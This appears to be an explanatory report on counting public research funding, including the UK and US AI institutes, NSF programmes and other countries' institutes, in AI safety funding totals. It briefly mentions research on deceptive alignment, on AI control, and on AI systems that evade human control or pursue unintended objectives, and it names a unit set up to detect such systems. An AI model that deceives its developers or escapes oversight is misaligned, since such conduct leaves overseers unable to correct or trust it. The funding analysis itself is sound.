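# Counting government and academic research funding in AI safety totals

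## What AI safety funding totals include and leave out

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, especially the severe harm that advanced systems could cause. Private donors, AI companies and governments all fund it. Published estimates of this funding come mostly from people in the field, who add up the amounts in donors' grant lists. The result is a philanthropic total, which is the sum of AI safety grants from private donors and foundations.

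Such a total makes the field look dependent on one or two donors. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of the field's funders from mid-2026, lists roughly $554 million of giving for 2025, though some rows may overlap. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gave $400 million of it, or 72%. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes the organisation and its main backer, the foundation Good Ventures, as "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding".

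None of the eleven rows in the *Bulletin*'s table is a government. Adding about $246 million of public money would reduce Coefficient Giving's share to 50% of the total. Whether governments spend that much depends on which of their research counts as AI safety, and on whether one counts money when governments promise it or when laboratories spend it.

### The published estimates

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) gives an early total by adding up the budgets of organisations that worked explicitly to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) from machine superintelligence. In 2014, almost the only such organisations were the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which together spent $1.75 million. Spending then roughly doubled each year,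 to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and the forecast for 2017 was $10.5 million.

For AI companies, the author estimated how much time individual researchers spent on safety and assumed a very rough cost of $300,000 per researcher. The author left out mainstream computer science research on verification or control because its relevance was harder to judge and its budgets were harder to find. The total could still include public money through the budgets of listed organisations, but the breakdown is by field of work, so it doesn't show that money separately.

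Later estimates started from the donors instead. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) put spending on potential risks from AI at about $40 million for 2019. 80,000 Hours is a careers organisation in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. 80,000 Hours averaged the AI grants in Open Philanthropy's database over 2017 to 2019, because the grants are large and irregular. It then added part of a guessed $30 million a year from the movement's other donors to long-term causes and to the movement itself.

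The three-year window behind the $40 million figure includes Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in March 2017, which alone accounts for $10 million a year unless the author's "minor adjustments" removed it. The author deliberately left out donors outside effective altruism, fearing that including them would bring in billions of dollars of global health, pandemic and climate spending. The figure therefore covers one movement's giving, but later writers have treated it as an estimate for the whole field. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), an analysis of 323 events in the field's history, lists it under "field-wide estimates".

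The fullest of these overviews is Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023), which McAleese updated in January 2025 with data for 2024. It quotes the two earlier estimates and Toby Ord's range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020, from *The Precipice*, then builds a new total from grant databases. For 2023, it counts about $46 million from Open Philanthropy and $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn mainly funds. Another $4.3 million came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, often to individuals. McAleese subtracted Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund to avoid counting them twice.

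McAleese notes that the post's main chart leaves out academic grants, smaller funds, individual donations and spending by AI companies. A separate list covers some of these, including about $32 million a year for safety teams at four companies and $11 million for academic research in 2023. Nearly all of the academic figure is from a new US National Science Foundation (NSF) programme, worth $10 million in each of 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of that $20 million.

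The largest dedicated public sum in McAleese's post is the £100 million (about $125 million) that the UK government announced in April 2023 for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the UK AI Security Institute. This exceeds the roughly $80 million from the three donors above in 2023, yet the post mentions it in one sentence and omits it from the closing list of other sources. It is reasonable to hesitate over counting it because the announcement gave no yearly schedule, so a reader using the post to compile a table for 2024 could not tell how many years the money was meant to cover.

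Even the philanthropic total is uncertain. Coefficient Giving estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times AI safety philanthropy in 2024, which implies about $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. The reader's table under McAleese's post came to $189 million for the same year. Coefficient Giving does not show how it reached its estimate, so the cause of the gap is unclear. One possible cause is grants that donors never publish. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts only Coefficient Giving's public grants, and its compiler does not know how much the others add up to.

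### Why public money was missing

One reason McAleese gives explicitly is the post's definition of AI safety, which covers research on risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks, but not fairness, privacy, disinformation or effects on jobs. Public funders seldom divide research this way. In 2022 UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, offered £117 million for centres to train doctoral students in AI. It listed "responsible and trustworthy AI" as one priority area, alongside health, agriculture, defence and others. In the call, it asked for AI that is secure, safe and reliable, and that people can investigate when it fails. Some of that work would surely meet McAleese's definition, but the call alone does not show how much, and the quick solution is to leave the funding out of the total.

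Convenience matters at least as much in deciding what gets counted. By McAleese's figures, Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety, at an average of $1.67 million a grant. That is about 200 entries in a public database, few enough for one person to read in a few days. By contrast, NSF spends about $1 billion a year on computer science, and the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council has a yearly budget of around £1 billion. Their AI safety projects are mixed in with everything else they fund.

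A short list also makes errors easy to catch. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025) classifies about $29 million of the $34.33 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave that year as AI funding. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists $35 million for the same fund, although it is meant to count only AI safety, so its compiler probably entered the fund's total for all causes. Finding a $6 million error like this in a national research council's records would take far longer.

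The third reason is timing, since there was little dedicated public money to miss before 2023. The UK taskforce and the NSF programme both date from that year, and in the *Genealogy*'s data the field's money is almost entirely philanthropic through 2020. (The *Genealogy* also concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023.) The estimates for 2016 and 2019 therefore probably missed little by leaving out governments, at least on a narrow definition of safety, but the same method misses much more when applied to 2025.

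### The forms public money takes

Public money reaches the field in three forms, each recorded differently. The most visible is the budget of an AI safety institute, meaning a government body that tests advanced AI or researches its risks, whatever its current name. This budget pays for staff, computing and outside contracts, and usually appears as a line in a ministry's accounts or in a government announcement.

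Programme grants are the second form. A public body invites proposals on a theme and funds the winners, most of them at universities. NSF's programme works this way. Institutes also make grants. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 each, up to £4 million in all, for projects on safeguarding societal systems. The institute's own budget may already include this money, so adding the two figures could count the grants twice.

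Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, is funding four projects at up to $165,000 a year each. The money comes under the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme, and the projects belong to an international coalition led by the UK AI Security Institute. The same project could therefore appear in the records of the Canadian institute, CIFAR and the coalition. The $1 million in the title covers more than one year, since four projects at the maximum would use $660,000 a year.

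The third form is universities' general funding, which covers the salaries of permanent academics, studentships not tied to a particular programme, and buildings. If a professor on a state-funded salary spends half the week on AI safety, the public is funding that work, but no grant record shows it. Counting it would require knowing how much time every relevant academic spends on AI safety. Analysts usually leave general funding out for that reason, and because the government did not assign the money to AI safety and would have paid it anyway.

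McAleese leaves out general university funding but acknowledges a problem with doing so. Universities teach the mathematics and computer science that safety researchers need, and their campuses house the research. Philanthropic totals include some spending on training and infrastructure, such as courses and shared offices, while the university equivalent is not counted. Leaving out general funding is still the practical choice, because any figure for it would be mostly guesswork, but it understates the public contribution.

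### From announcement to outturn

A private donor's grant typically appears in public once, when the donor lists it. Government funding passes through several stages, and the amount can differ at each one. The table shows these stages for an invented grant to a university centre.

| Stage | Meaning | The invented grant |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | A minister or agency states an intention | January 2025: a minister promises a university centre for AI safety, with $20 million over four years |
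| Authorisation | A law permits spending up to an amount but provides no money | March 2025: the legislature permits up to $5 million a year for four years |
| Appropriation or allocation | A legislature or ministry assigns money to a body for a given year | May 2025: the budget gives the research agency $3 million for the centre in 2025 |
| Award | A funder promises a grant to a named recipient, often for several years | July 2025: the agency chooses a university and promises it $12 million over four years |
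| Outturn | The accounts show what the body actually spent in the year | December 2025: spending on the centre comes to $0.8 million, because hiring took until the autumn |

Any of these amounts could be counted as AI safety funding for 2025, and the largest is 25 times the smallest. The agency has $3 million of the award so far, and the other $9 million depends on budgets that no legislature has passed yet. Not every country has all five stages. The US Congress authorises and appropriates money in separate steps, while in other systems a ministry may allocate money from a budget it already holds.

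Philanthropic pledges can also exceed the AI safety grants that can be identified. The FTX Future Fund, a donor that collapsed in November 2022 with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, pledged about $160 million at its launch, but the *Genealogy* finds only $18.7 million in named AI safety grants. The same dataset lists the UK's £100 million and Canada's CAD$50 million over five years as stated programme budgets, which are closer to announcements than to actual spending.

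The published totals also differ in when they count a grant. The Centre for Effective Altruism tried to count money when the work was done. For a round of grants that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, awarded in 2015, the Centre assumed no spending in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, partly because money takes months to pass through university bureaucracies. McAleese's chart counts all of a multi-year grant in the year it was awarded. Open Philanthropy's $11 million for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, covers five years, or $2.2 million a year if spread evenly, but the chart puts all of it in 2021.

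Outturn, or actual spending, is the best measure of how much work the money supported, but accounts are published late and often do not separate AI safety from other spending. Donors publish their awards, so it makes sense to compare them with government awards, spreading multi-year grants on both sides over their terms. An institute does not award its running costs to anyone, so the nearest equivalent is its yearly allocation, or the outturn once the accounts are published.

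### Strict, middle and broad counts

The other choice is what to call safety, and three counts cover most of the positions people take.

The strict count uses the main philanthropic funders' definition of safety, so it includes only work aimed at severe risks from advanced AI. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen describe Coefficient Giving's focus as the highest-stakes risks, "like catastrophic misuse or loss of control".

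The middle count adds technical work whose methods are plausibly relevant to those risks, even if the researchers had other goals. It includes work on topics such as robustness (keeping a system reliable under unusual or hostile inputs) and interpretability (studying how a model works internally).

The broad count includes everything that a public funder labels safe, trustworthy or responsible AI, so it covers much of the work on fairness, privacy and disinformation that McAleese excluded.

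The philanthropic estimates are strict counts in principle, but not consistently in practice. McAleese includes the full $10 million a year of the NSF programme, which McAleese understood from its description to cover adversarial robustness, anomaly detection, interpretability and "maybe deceptive alignment" (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims). Most of that belongs in the middle count. Donors fund similar work. Berger and Oehlsen list adversarial robustness and various forms of interpretability among the research they find valuable. An interpretability project can therefore be counted automatically when Coefficient Giving funds it, but left out when a research council funds much the same thing. A comparison will overstate philanthropy's share if it accepts donors' grants by their label but requires evidence that each public grant is connected to severe risk.

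## Reading the budgets of government AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute looks like the easiest public funder to add to a total, because most of its budget goes to work on the risks of AI. But governments often publish several figures for the same institute. Some are promises and others are plans, they cover anything from one year to five, and a few belong to a larger body that the institute is part of. Turning them into an amount for a given year takes four steps:

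1. Find the allocation. The best source is a table of planned budgets by year from the parent department, or the instructions that a legislature attaches to a spending law. A minister's announcement will do if there is nothing else.
2. Find the outturn in the parent department's accounts, which usually appear a few months after the year ends. If there is no separate figure for the institute, keep the allocation and label it as a plan.
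3. Separate spending on staff, computing and external grants. The grants are the part most likely to enter a total twice.
4. Assign the money to years. The UK government's financial year runs from April to March and the US government's from October to September, while donors' figures are mostly for calendar years.

### The UK AI Security Institute's planned budget

The UK government turned its Foundation Model Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as a directorate, or internal division, of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its money was therefore part of the department's budget.

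DSIT (2025) gives the clearest allocation, in a table of its research and development plans. The UK institute has £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million over those four years. At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, £66 million is about $89 million. The ten rows other than Coefficient Giving's in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* total roughly $154 million for 2025, so the institute's planned 2025/26 budget is more than half of what those donors gave.

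The £60 million a year is a 9% cut followed by a freeze. With inflation at 2%, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy about as much as £55 million did in 2025/26. DSIT's total research budget grows faster than inflation from 2026/27, but the department planned the institute's funding only "to maintain current operations". The department also says that all the figures in the table are a guide and may differ from actual spending, because it can move money between years or take it from programmes that underspend.

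The same £240 million has appeared in at least three publications. Civil Service World reported it in 2025 as part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, most of which is for other things, such as computing for researchers. DSIT published the yearly split in October 2025 and repeated the total in its annual report in July 2026. Someone working through press releases could easily count it as new funding each time.

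The £100 million that the government announced for the taskforce in April 2023 is harder to assign to specific years. Two financial years, 2023/24 and 2024/25, fall between the announcement and the £66 million for 2025/26. If the money covered both years evenly, the budget was £50 million a year, which is a reasonable entry for either year if labelled "estimate". DSIT's table starts in 2025/26, so it can't be used to check this split. Some of the £100 million may also have lasted into 2025/26 and already be included in the £66 million. Adding £100 million, £66 million and £240 million to get £406 million could therefore count some money twice.

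### The extra £120 million

On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, twice its planned annual budget (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The announcement doesn't specify the period this money covers, although it does specify £10 million a year for studying how AI will affect jobs.

The yearly figure depends heavily on how many years the £120 million covers, which is not stated. The table assumes four different periods, divides the £120 million equally across the years in each, and adds one year's share to the existing £60 million.

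| Years that the £120 million covers | Extra per year | Institute's budget in those years |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £30 million | £90 million |
| 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £40 million | £100 million |
| 2027/28 and 2028/29 | £60 million | £120 million |
| 2027/28 only | £120 million | £180 million |

The first two rows seem most likely, because the money adds to plans that run until 2029/30. Spending it all in one year would triple the institute's budget and then cut it by two thirds, which seems unlikely for a body that depends on specialist staff. A working figure of £90 million to £100 million a year is therefore sensible, but it relies on a guess about when the money will be spent. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) also refers to a future spending review, which could change the £60 million a year used as the baseline in every row.

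None of the £120 million belongs in a table for 2025, but a compiler who looks up the institute late in 2026 will find the new money first and may compare it with donors' grants from a year earlier.

The institute's share of the Budget package is also easy to overstate. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, of which the institute gets £120 million, or about 17%. Other items include £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield. These pay for defences against biological and cyber threats, often using AI, and donors would usually classify them as biosecurity or cybersecurity. The biosecurity money also comes with up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which are private gifts in kind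 and don't belong in a public total.

The £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit is harder to classify. Koopman describes the unit's job as detecting and responding to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. This is close to what donors mean by loss of control, so most people would want the money in a strict count. It should be a separate item unless the AI Security Institute hosts the unit and the money becomes part of the institute's budget.

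### Checking the plan against the accounts

DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) covers the year for which the department planned to spend £66 million on the institute. Its summary chart divides the £15.5 billion spent by the department and its agencies into lines much bigger than the institute's budget. The institute's spending is probably in the £198 million line for supporting the "digital, broadcasting and media sectors", because a memorandum on the department's revised budget for that year lists AI under the same heading, together with broadband and other digital programmes (DSIT, 2026). If so, £66 million would be a third of the line, but a reader of the chart still could not tell whether the institute had spent £66 million or £50 million.

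Other bodies in the accounts give some idea of how far spending can differ from a plan. The research agency ARIA, which has its own budget, spent £152 million, 17% less than the planned £184 million. The UK Space Agency spent £756 million, 13% more than the planned £668 million, though the higher figure may include spending outside the research budget. Applying these ratios to the institute's planned £66 million gives a range of about £55 million to £75 million. This range is based on only two agencies, but it is better than treating the plan as exact.

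Searching budget documents for "AI" can also turn up funding that isn't for safety. DSIT's memorandum includes £40.5 million for AI Exemplars, a programme that tests ways of using AI in public services. That is equal to nearly two thirds of the institute's budget. Amounts can also change between stages, as the government announced the programme at £42 million in March 2025.

From 2026/27 the institute's spending will appear in the Cabinet Office's accounts instead of DSIT's. *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) announced in July that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption. The government is dividing DSIT's remaining work among other departments. The Cabinet Office may well report all of its AI spending in one line, much of which would be for adoption.

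The move could also lead to money being counted twice. When a programme changes department, the accounts often restate earlier years as if it had always been in its new home. DSIT restated its 2024/25 outturn this way after it took over government cyber security from the Cabinet Office. If the Cabinet Office does the same for the institute, spending for 2025/26 will appear in both DSIT's original accounts and the Cabinet Office's comparison figures. But a restatement could help a researcher who wants the outturn, because the difference between the Cabinet Office's old and new figures would roughly equal the cost of the transferred AI work.

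Converting fiscal years to calendar years changes little while the budget is steady. The figure for calendar 2026 is a quarter of the 2025/26 budget (£16.5 million) plus three quarters of the 2026/27 budget (£45 million), or £61.5 million before any of the new money. The conversion would matter more if the £120 million all arrived in one fiscal year. If the budget were £180 million in 2027/28 and £60 million in the years on either side, the figure would be £150 million for calendar 2027 and £90 million for calendar 2028.

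### Staff, computing and grants

Staff numbers, which can be used to estimate a missing budget, would give a poor estimate for the UK institute. DSIT's annual report puts the institute's technical staff at over 100, and *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech by the AI minister, gives a similar number. At the $300,000 per researcher that the Centre for Effective Altruism assumed for AI companies, 100 technical staff would cost $30 million a year, or about a third of the institute's planned budget for 2025/26. The rest has to cover other staff, computing, contractors and grants.

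An institute's budget can also leave out computing that it uses. DSIT separately funds national computing for AI research, including the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. If the institute uses such a machine without paying for it, the £66 million omits some of the public money supporting its work. Adding the price of the whole machine would be a much bigger error, because most of its users work on other things. The practical choice is to leave shared computing out and note that the institute's figure is slightly low.

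The institute's own grant schemes are small by comparison. In May 2024, the government announced up to £8.5 million for work on safeguarding societal systems. The institute launched its Systemic Safety Grants later that year, with a first round of seed grants worth up to £4 million in total and £200,000 per project. The Challenge Fund followed in 2025, with £5 million and the same limit per project. It funds research on topics such as safeguards, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) and control (keeping a system safe even if its aims are wrong).

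If every grant were at the £200,000 limit, the £4 million would pay for 20 projects and the £5 million for 25. Together, the two amounts equal 14% of the institute's planned budget for 2025/26, but the yearly share is lower because they cover more than one year. The institute also leads the larger Alignment Project, which combines its money with contributions from other governments, companies and charities.

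The simplest way to avoid counting grants twice is to count the institute's full budget and then exclude its grants wherever else they appear. The institute ran the Systemic Safety Grants with UK Research and Innovation, so they may also appear in that body's records. They could also be recorded as income in a university's accounts. A list of the institute's awards, with recipients and dates, makes these duplicates fairly easy to find.

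### US CAISI and the meaning of "up to"

US CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. For fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, Congress assigned at least $55 million to NIST's work on AI, including up to $10 million for US CAISI.

NIST must spend at least $55 million on AI as a whole, but under the same instruction it may give US CAISI any amount up to $10 million, including nothing. A table should therefore list the centre's fiscal 2026 allocation as a maximum of $10 million. Only a record of actual spending would show how much of it the centre used.

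Entering $55 million as the US CAISI budget overstates it by at least $45 million. The rest of the money is for NIST's other AI work, such as measurement research and guidance for companies. Some of that work could be included in a middle or broad count as NIST research, after checking what each project does. The mistake also distorts comparisons between countries and inflates combined totals. The UK institute's $89 million and US CAISI's $10 million add up to $99 million, but using $55 million for CAISI raises the total to $144 million, which is 45% too high.

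A second figure in circulation, $20 million a year, comes from a House bill that would authorise that amount for the centre. It counts as zero because an authorisation does not provide any money. Even if the bill became law, Congress might appropriate less, as it often does. A $100 million amendment, which its sponsor withdrew, also adds nothing to the total, though it shows that at least one member of Congress wanted a centre ten times the size.

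Figures for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, need the same care. The president's budget request and a committee's draft spending bill are both proposals. Until Congress passes a full-year budget, agencies usually run on temporary funding at about the previous year's rate, so the $10 million maximum is the best available figure and again needs a label. For calendar 2026, three quarters of the money comes from fiscal 2026 and one quarter from fiscal 2027.

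The $10 million limit may not cover all of NIST's support for the centre, because staff from other NIST programmes can work on the centre's projects while their own programmes pay them. As with shared computing in the UK, the total should exclude this support unless NIST publishes an amount.

### Institutes in other countries

Other governments publish less. The table lists the amounts each government stated around the time it set up its institute, not what it actually spent. The table includes the European Commission's AI Office because the office tests advanced models, although its main job is to enforce the EU's AI Act.

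| Body | Amount | Period | Stage and origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years | Announcement, 2024 federal budget |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | From 2026 | Announcement, National AI Plan of December 2025 |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | S$50 million, for its host | From 2022 | Announcement, launch of the Digital Trust Centre |
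| IndiaAI Safety Institute | ₹204.6 million, for the wider programme | Five years from 2024 | Allocation, "Safe and Trusted AI" part of the IndiaAI Mission |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Within its host's budget | – | Host: Information-technology Promotion Agency |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | Within its host's budget | – | Host: Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute |
| EU AI Office | €9.08 million, for outside technical help only | From 2025 | Call for bids; staff costs are within the Commission's budget |

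Canada's figure is the easiest to use. It averages C$10 million a year, though a new institute usually spends less than that at first while it hires. The figure may already include the CIFAR grants that Brooks describes, so they should be added only after checking that they are separate money. The Australian sum also covers more than the first year of work, so it should be spread across its term.

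The amounts for Singapore and India are upper limits. Singapore funded its Digital Trust Centre two years before naming it the country's AI safety institute, and the centre also works on privacy-protecting technology. India's ₹204.6 million over five years (only about $2.5 million) covers university projects on subjects such as bias as well as the institute.

The EU figure has the opposite problem because it leaves out the AI Office's own safety staff. The €9.08 million is for contractors who will help the Office assess severe risks from general-purpose models, so nearly all of it fits a strict count. Counting the entire Office would add a lot of unrelated work, such as enforcing other rules and promoting AI in Europe. It would be best to add only the cost of the safety unit, if the Commission published it.

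For Japan and Korea, an empty cell is more accurate than a zero, because both countries pay for an institute. A total that leaves them out is a minimum and should be labeled as one. The missing amount is probably modest, because the institutes outside the UK with known budgets are small. Canada's C$10 million a year is about US$7 million, which is less than the difference between the first two rows for the UK's extra £120 million.

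### How much of the work is safety research

Counting an institute's whole budget as AI safety funding assumes that all its work is AI safety. For the UK institute, this is nearly true even on a strict count. DSIT reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, and that its main publication of the year examined what they can do in cyber security, chemistry and biology. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) described the institute's current work as evaluating the latest models and planning with the National Cyber Security Centre how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision.

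Cyber testing is the part people are most likely to question. It belongs in a strict count when the aim is to find out whether a model could help an attacker or evade human control. The same tests would count automatically if Coefficient Giving paid for them. But using AI to protect ordinary computer systems is cyber defence, whichever body pays for it. The Cabinet Office describes pilots of this kind that found over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems.

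Work on standards is harder to classify. Narayan expects the institute to play a significant role in shaping technical standards. A standard for testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is plainly safety work. A standard for reporting a model's accuracy in the same format across companies is much less connected to severe risks, so it would fit better in a broad count.

A count of research alone should leave out policy advice, which is not research in the usual sense. But philanthropic totals normally include grants to policy organisations, so excluding only an institute's policy staff makes government funding look too small by comparison. An analyst who wants to count only research has to remove policy work from both totals.

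The UK institute's change of name from "safety" to "security" has an uncertain effect on the share of its budget that counts as AI safety. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a ministerial statement from the month of the change, emphasises national security and protecting people from crime. The government also announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. Dropping work on bias, which only a broad count would include, raises the share that fits a strict count. Research on fraud or abusive images lowers it, because those harms, though serious, are not what the main donors mean by severe risks from advanced AI.

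A breakdown of spending by team would show what share of the UK institute's budget to count. Without one, a reasonable approach is to count all of it and then test a lower share. At 80%, the £66 million for 2025/26 becomes about £53 million. This £13 million reduction is similar in size to the possible gap between planned and actual spending.

The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department removed the word "safety" from the centre's name and made it the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing and standards. The centre still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also assesses foreign AI systems and opposes foreign rules that the department considers a burden on American companies, neither of which is safety research. It is reasonable to count only part of its budget, but this has little effect on a total. Halving the share counted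 for US CAISI removes at most $5 million, compared with about $44 million for the UK institute.

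## Counting NSF and other US research programmes

The US government funds far more AI research through grants and contracts than through US CAISI, and very little of that research is funded under a budget line called AI safety. NSF is a good place to start because it publishes its calls and awards, and one of its programmes was about safety from the beginning.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

Open Philanthropy helped to fund the $20 million programme that McAleese counted. The programme opened in February 2023 with NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). NSF expected to make about nine awards a year. Up to five "foundation" projects could receive at most $800,000 each over three years, and up to four "synergy" projects could receive at most $1.5 million each over four years. Nine projects at those limits would cost $10 million, the year's budget.

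A learning-enabled system is any system that includes machine learning, such as a chatbot or a self-driving car. Applicants had to define safety for the whole system in plain English, list their assumptions about its surroundings, and show by proof or experiment how far the system met that definition. One failure that concerned NSF was a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what the main donors worry about. But the call excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so much of the adversarial robustness work that McAleese expected the programme to cover would have needed other funding.

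NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects in the first round, an average of about $990,000 each. That is 9% more money and two more projects than planned.

Two of the 11 projects focus on generative AI. Researchers at Harvard are seeking mathematical assurances that such systems will behave as intended in the near and long term. A team from UCLA and the University of Illinois is developing ways to check and enforce safety constraints on what AI systems generate. Most of the other projects concern machines that act in the physical world. A Princeton project, for example, is about monitoring robots and self-driving cars and intervening when necessary. Researchers at Virginia Tech and Berkeley are testing how learning-based power systems cope with rare events.

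This mix reflects who applied. Most of the programme's researchers come from control theory, cyber-physical systems (computers that run physical equipment) or formal methods (proving that a system meets a specification), according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). Definitions of safety discussed at the workshop ranged from a drone not hitting the ceiling to "avoiding catastrophic failures".

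A strict count would probably include the Harvard project and might include the UCLA one. If both received average awards, that comes to $1 million to $2 million of the $10.9 million. A middle count would include the whole amount if methods for robustness and monitoring qualify regardless of which machine the researchers test them on.

For the second round, in 2024, the planned $10 million is a usable placeholder, but the sum of the awards would be better. NSF asked applicants to start their titles with "SLES", which makes the awards fairly easy to find. Collaborating universities may each hold a separate award with the same title, and a compiler should add these together instead of deleting them as duplicates. Despite its title, NSF's *Security Foundations of Safe Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, a $594,777 award to Notre Dame, is an early-career grant from outside the programme,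 on the kind of security that the call excluded.

NSF's records also contain real duplicates. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes a first-round project shared with the University of Nebraska. The same abstract appears under a newer NSF award number, 2612141, for up to $400,000 until July 2027. Perhaps a researcher changed university and NSF moved the remaining money to a new award. If the old record still shows its original value, adding the two awards would count up to $400,000 twice.

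The programme seems to have ended with the second round, since the call had only two deadlines and NSF has archived it. The research continues, though. CPS-VO, an online hub for researchers in cyber-physical systems, lists one second-round award running from October 2024 to September 2027, and a four-year project from that round would last into 2028. Spread over three to four years, the $10.9 million and the planned $10 million come to about $6 million a year while both rounds are active. A 2025 table of new awards alone would show nothing for the programme.

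### Why NSF's AI budget is not a safety figure

NSF's AI budget line is probably a poor estimate of the rest of its contribution. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of the fiscal 2026 budget request, lists $635.65 million in the plan for fiscal 2024 and $655.23 million in the request for 2026. The safety programme's $10 million for 2024 is 1.6% of that year's figure.

The line includes research on explainability, robustness and reliable software but gives no separate amounts for them. The same total also pays for computer vision, robotics, computer chips, applications in farming and health, education, and access to large computers. According to a footnote, the money may overlap with other NSF topics and programmes. Some of NSF's AI money goes to start-ups rather than university research. NSF's *AI Impacts* mentions over $200 million in 2025 for about 400 AI start-ups.

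Figures for NSF's AI spending also disagree. GovCIO reported over $800 million of "AI-related activities" in fiscal 2023, about $165 million more than the plan for fiscal 2024. The gap is more likely to come from different definitions than from a sudden cut. It is eight times the size of the entire safety programme.

A rise in NSF's AI budget line would not necessarily mean more money for safety. The 2026 request increased the total by 3%, but it cut the computer science directorate's part by 17%, from $342 million to $285 million, and raised biology's from $20 million to $50 million. Scientific American reported that in July 2026 the White House science adviser pledged $5 billion for AI in science, partly from NSF's budget. This could greatly increase NSF's AI spending without funding any safety work.

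### Institutes, cybersecurity and core grants

The alternative is to go through NSF's other programmes and pick out the relevant parts. The largest single awards are for its National AI Research Institutes, groups of universities that typically get about $20 million over five years. The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society, led by the University of Maryland, started in 2023 with $20 million from NSF and NIST. It largely studies how the public can take part in designing and governing AI. A broad count would include all $4 million a year, while a strict one would include little of it.

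Another institute, started in 2020, has "trustworthy AI" in its name but works on weather, climate and the oceans. The broad count's definition is loose enough to include it. In a later round, NSF announced $100 million for five institutes and a central hub, on topics such as mental health, drug development and new materials. None of the listed topics is safety, so this money should be left out of all three counts unless individual projects qualify.

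Some of the institutes' money comes from other federal agencies or from companies. Five other federal departments or their agencies contributed to an earlier round of seven institutes, as did IBM. Capital One and Intel were partners in the $100 million round. A total for public funding should leave out whatever the companies paid.

Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace is NSF's cybersecurity programme, and "trustworthy" refers to computer systems in general. Much of its money goes to subjects such as cryptography, network security and privacy, so the programme's total doesn't belong in any of the counts. Individual awards might belong. For example, a grant to study attacks on language models fits the middle count. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists the programme separately from AI among its agency-wide investments, but NSF's AI line also covers "the interplay of AI and cybersecurity",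 so both could include the same award.

Core computer science grants are the biggest uncertainty. They support researchers' own ideas across the field, and a typical small project gets up to about $600,000 over three years. One of them, NSF's *Controlling Generative Models*, provides $594,753 for work on unpredictable and harmful outputs. NSF's cyber-physical systems programme also gives the University of Colorado $600,000 to verify AI-enabled autonomous systems, a project that would have fit in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

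Other awards are closer to what philanthropic donors fund. NSF is paying for shared infrastructure to test the safety of language models, including a collection of attacks and defences and a public competition. It also supports research on making large pretrained models robust, partly by training language models to correct themselves when attacked. *Beyond SFT* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to make reasoning models safer, acknowledges two core awards and an early-career award. The acknowledgement doesn't show how much of each award paid for the paper, so it doesn't alone justify counting all three in full.

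The largest candidate for the middle count outside the dedicated programme is NSF's $9 million grant to Northeastern University for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a platform that gives researchers the access to large language models' internal computations that interpretability research needs. The grant is nearly as large as the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, but someone who searched only for "safety" could easily miss it.

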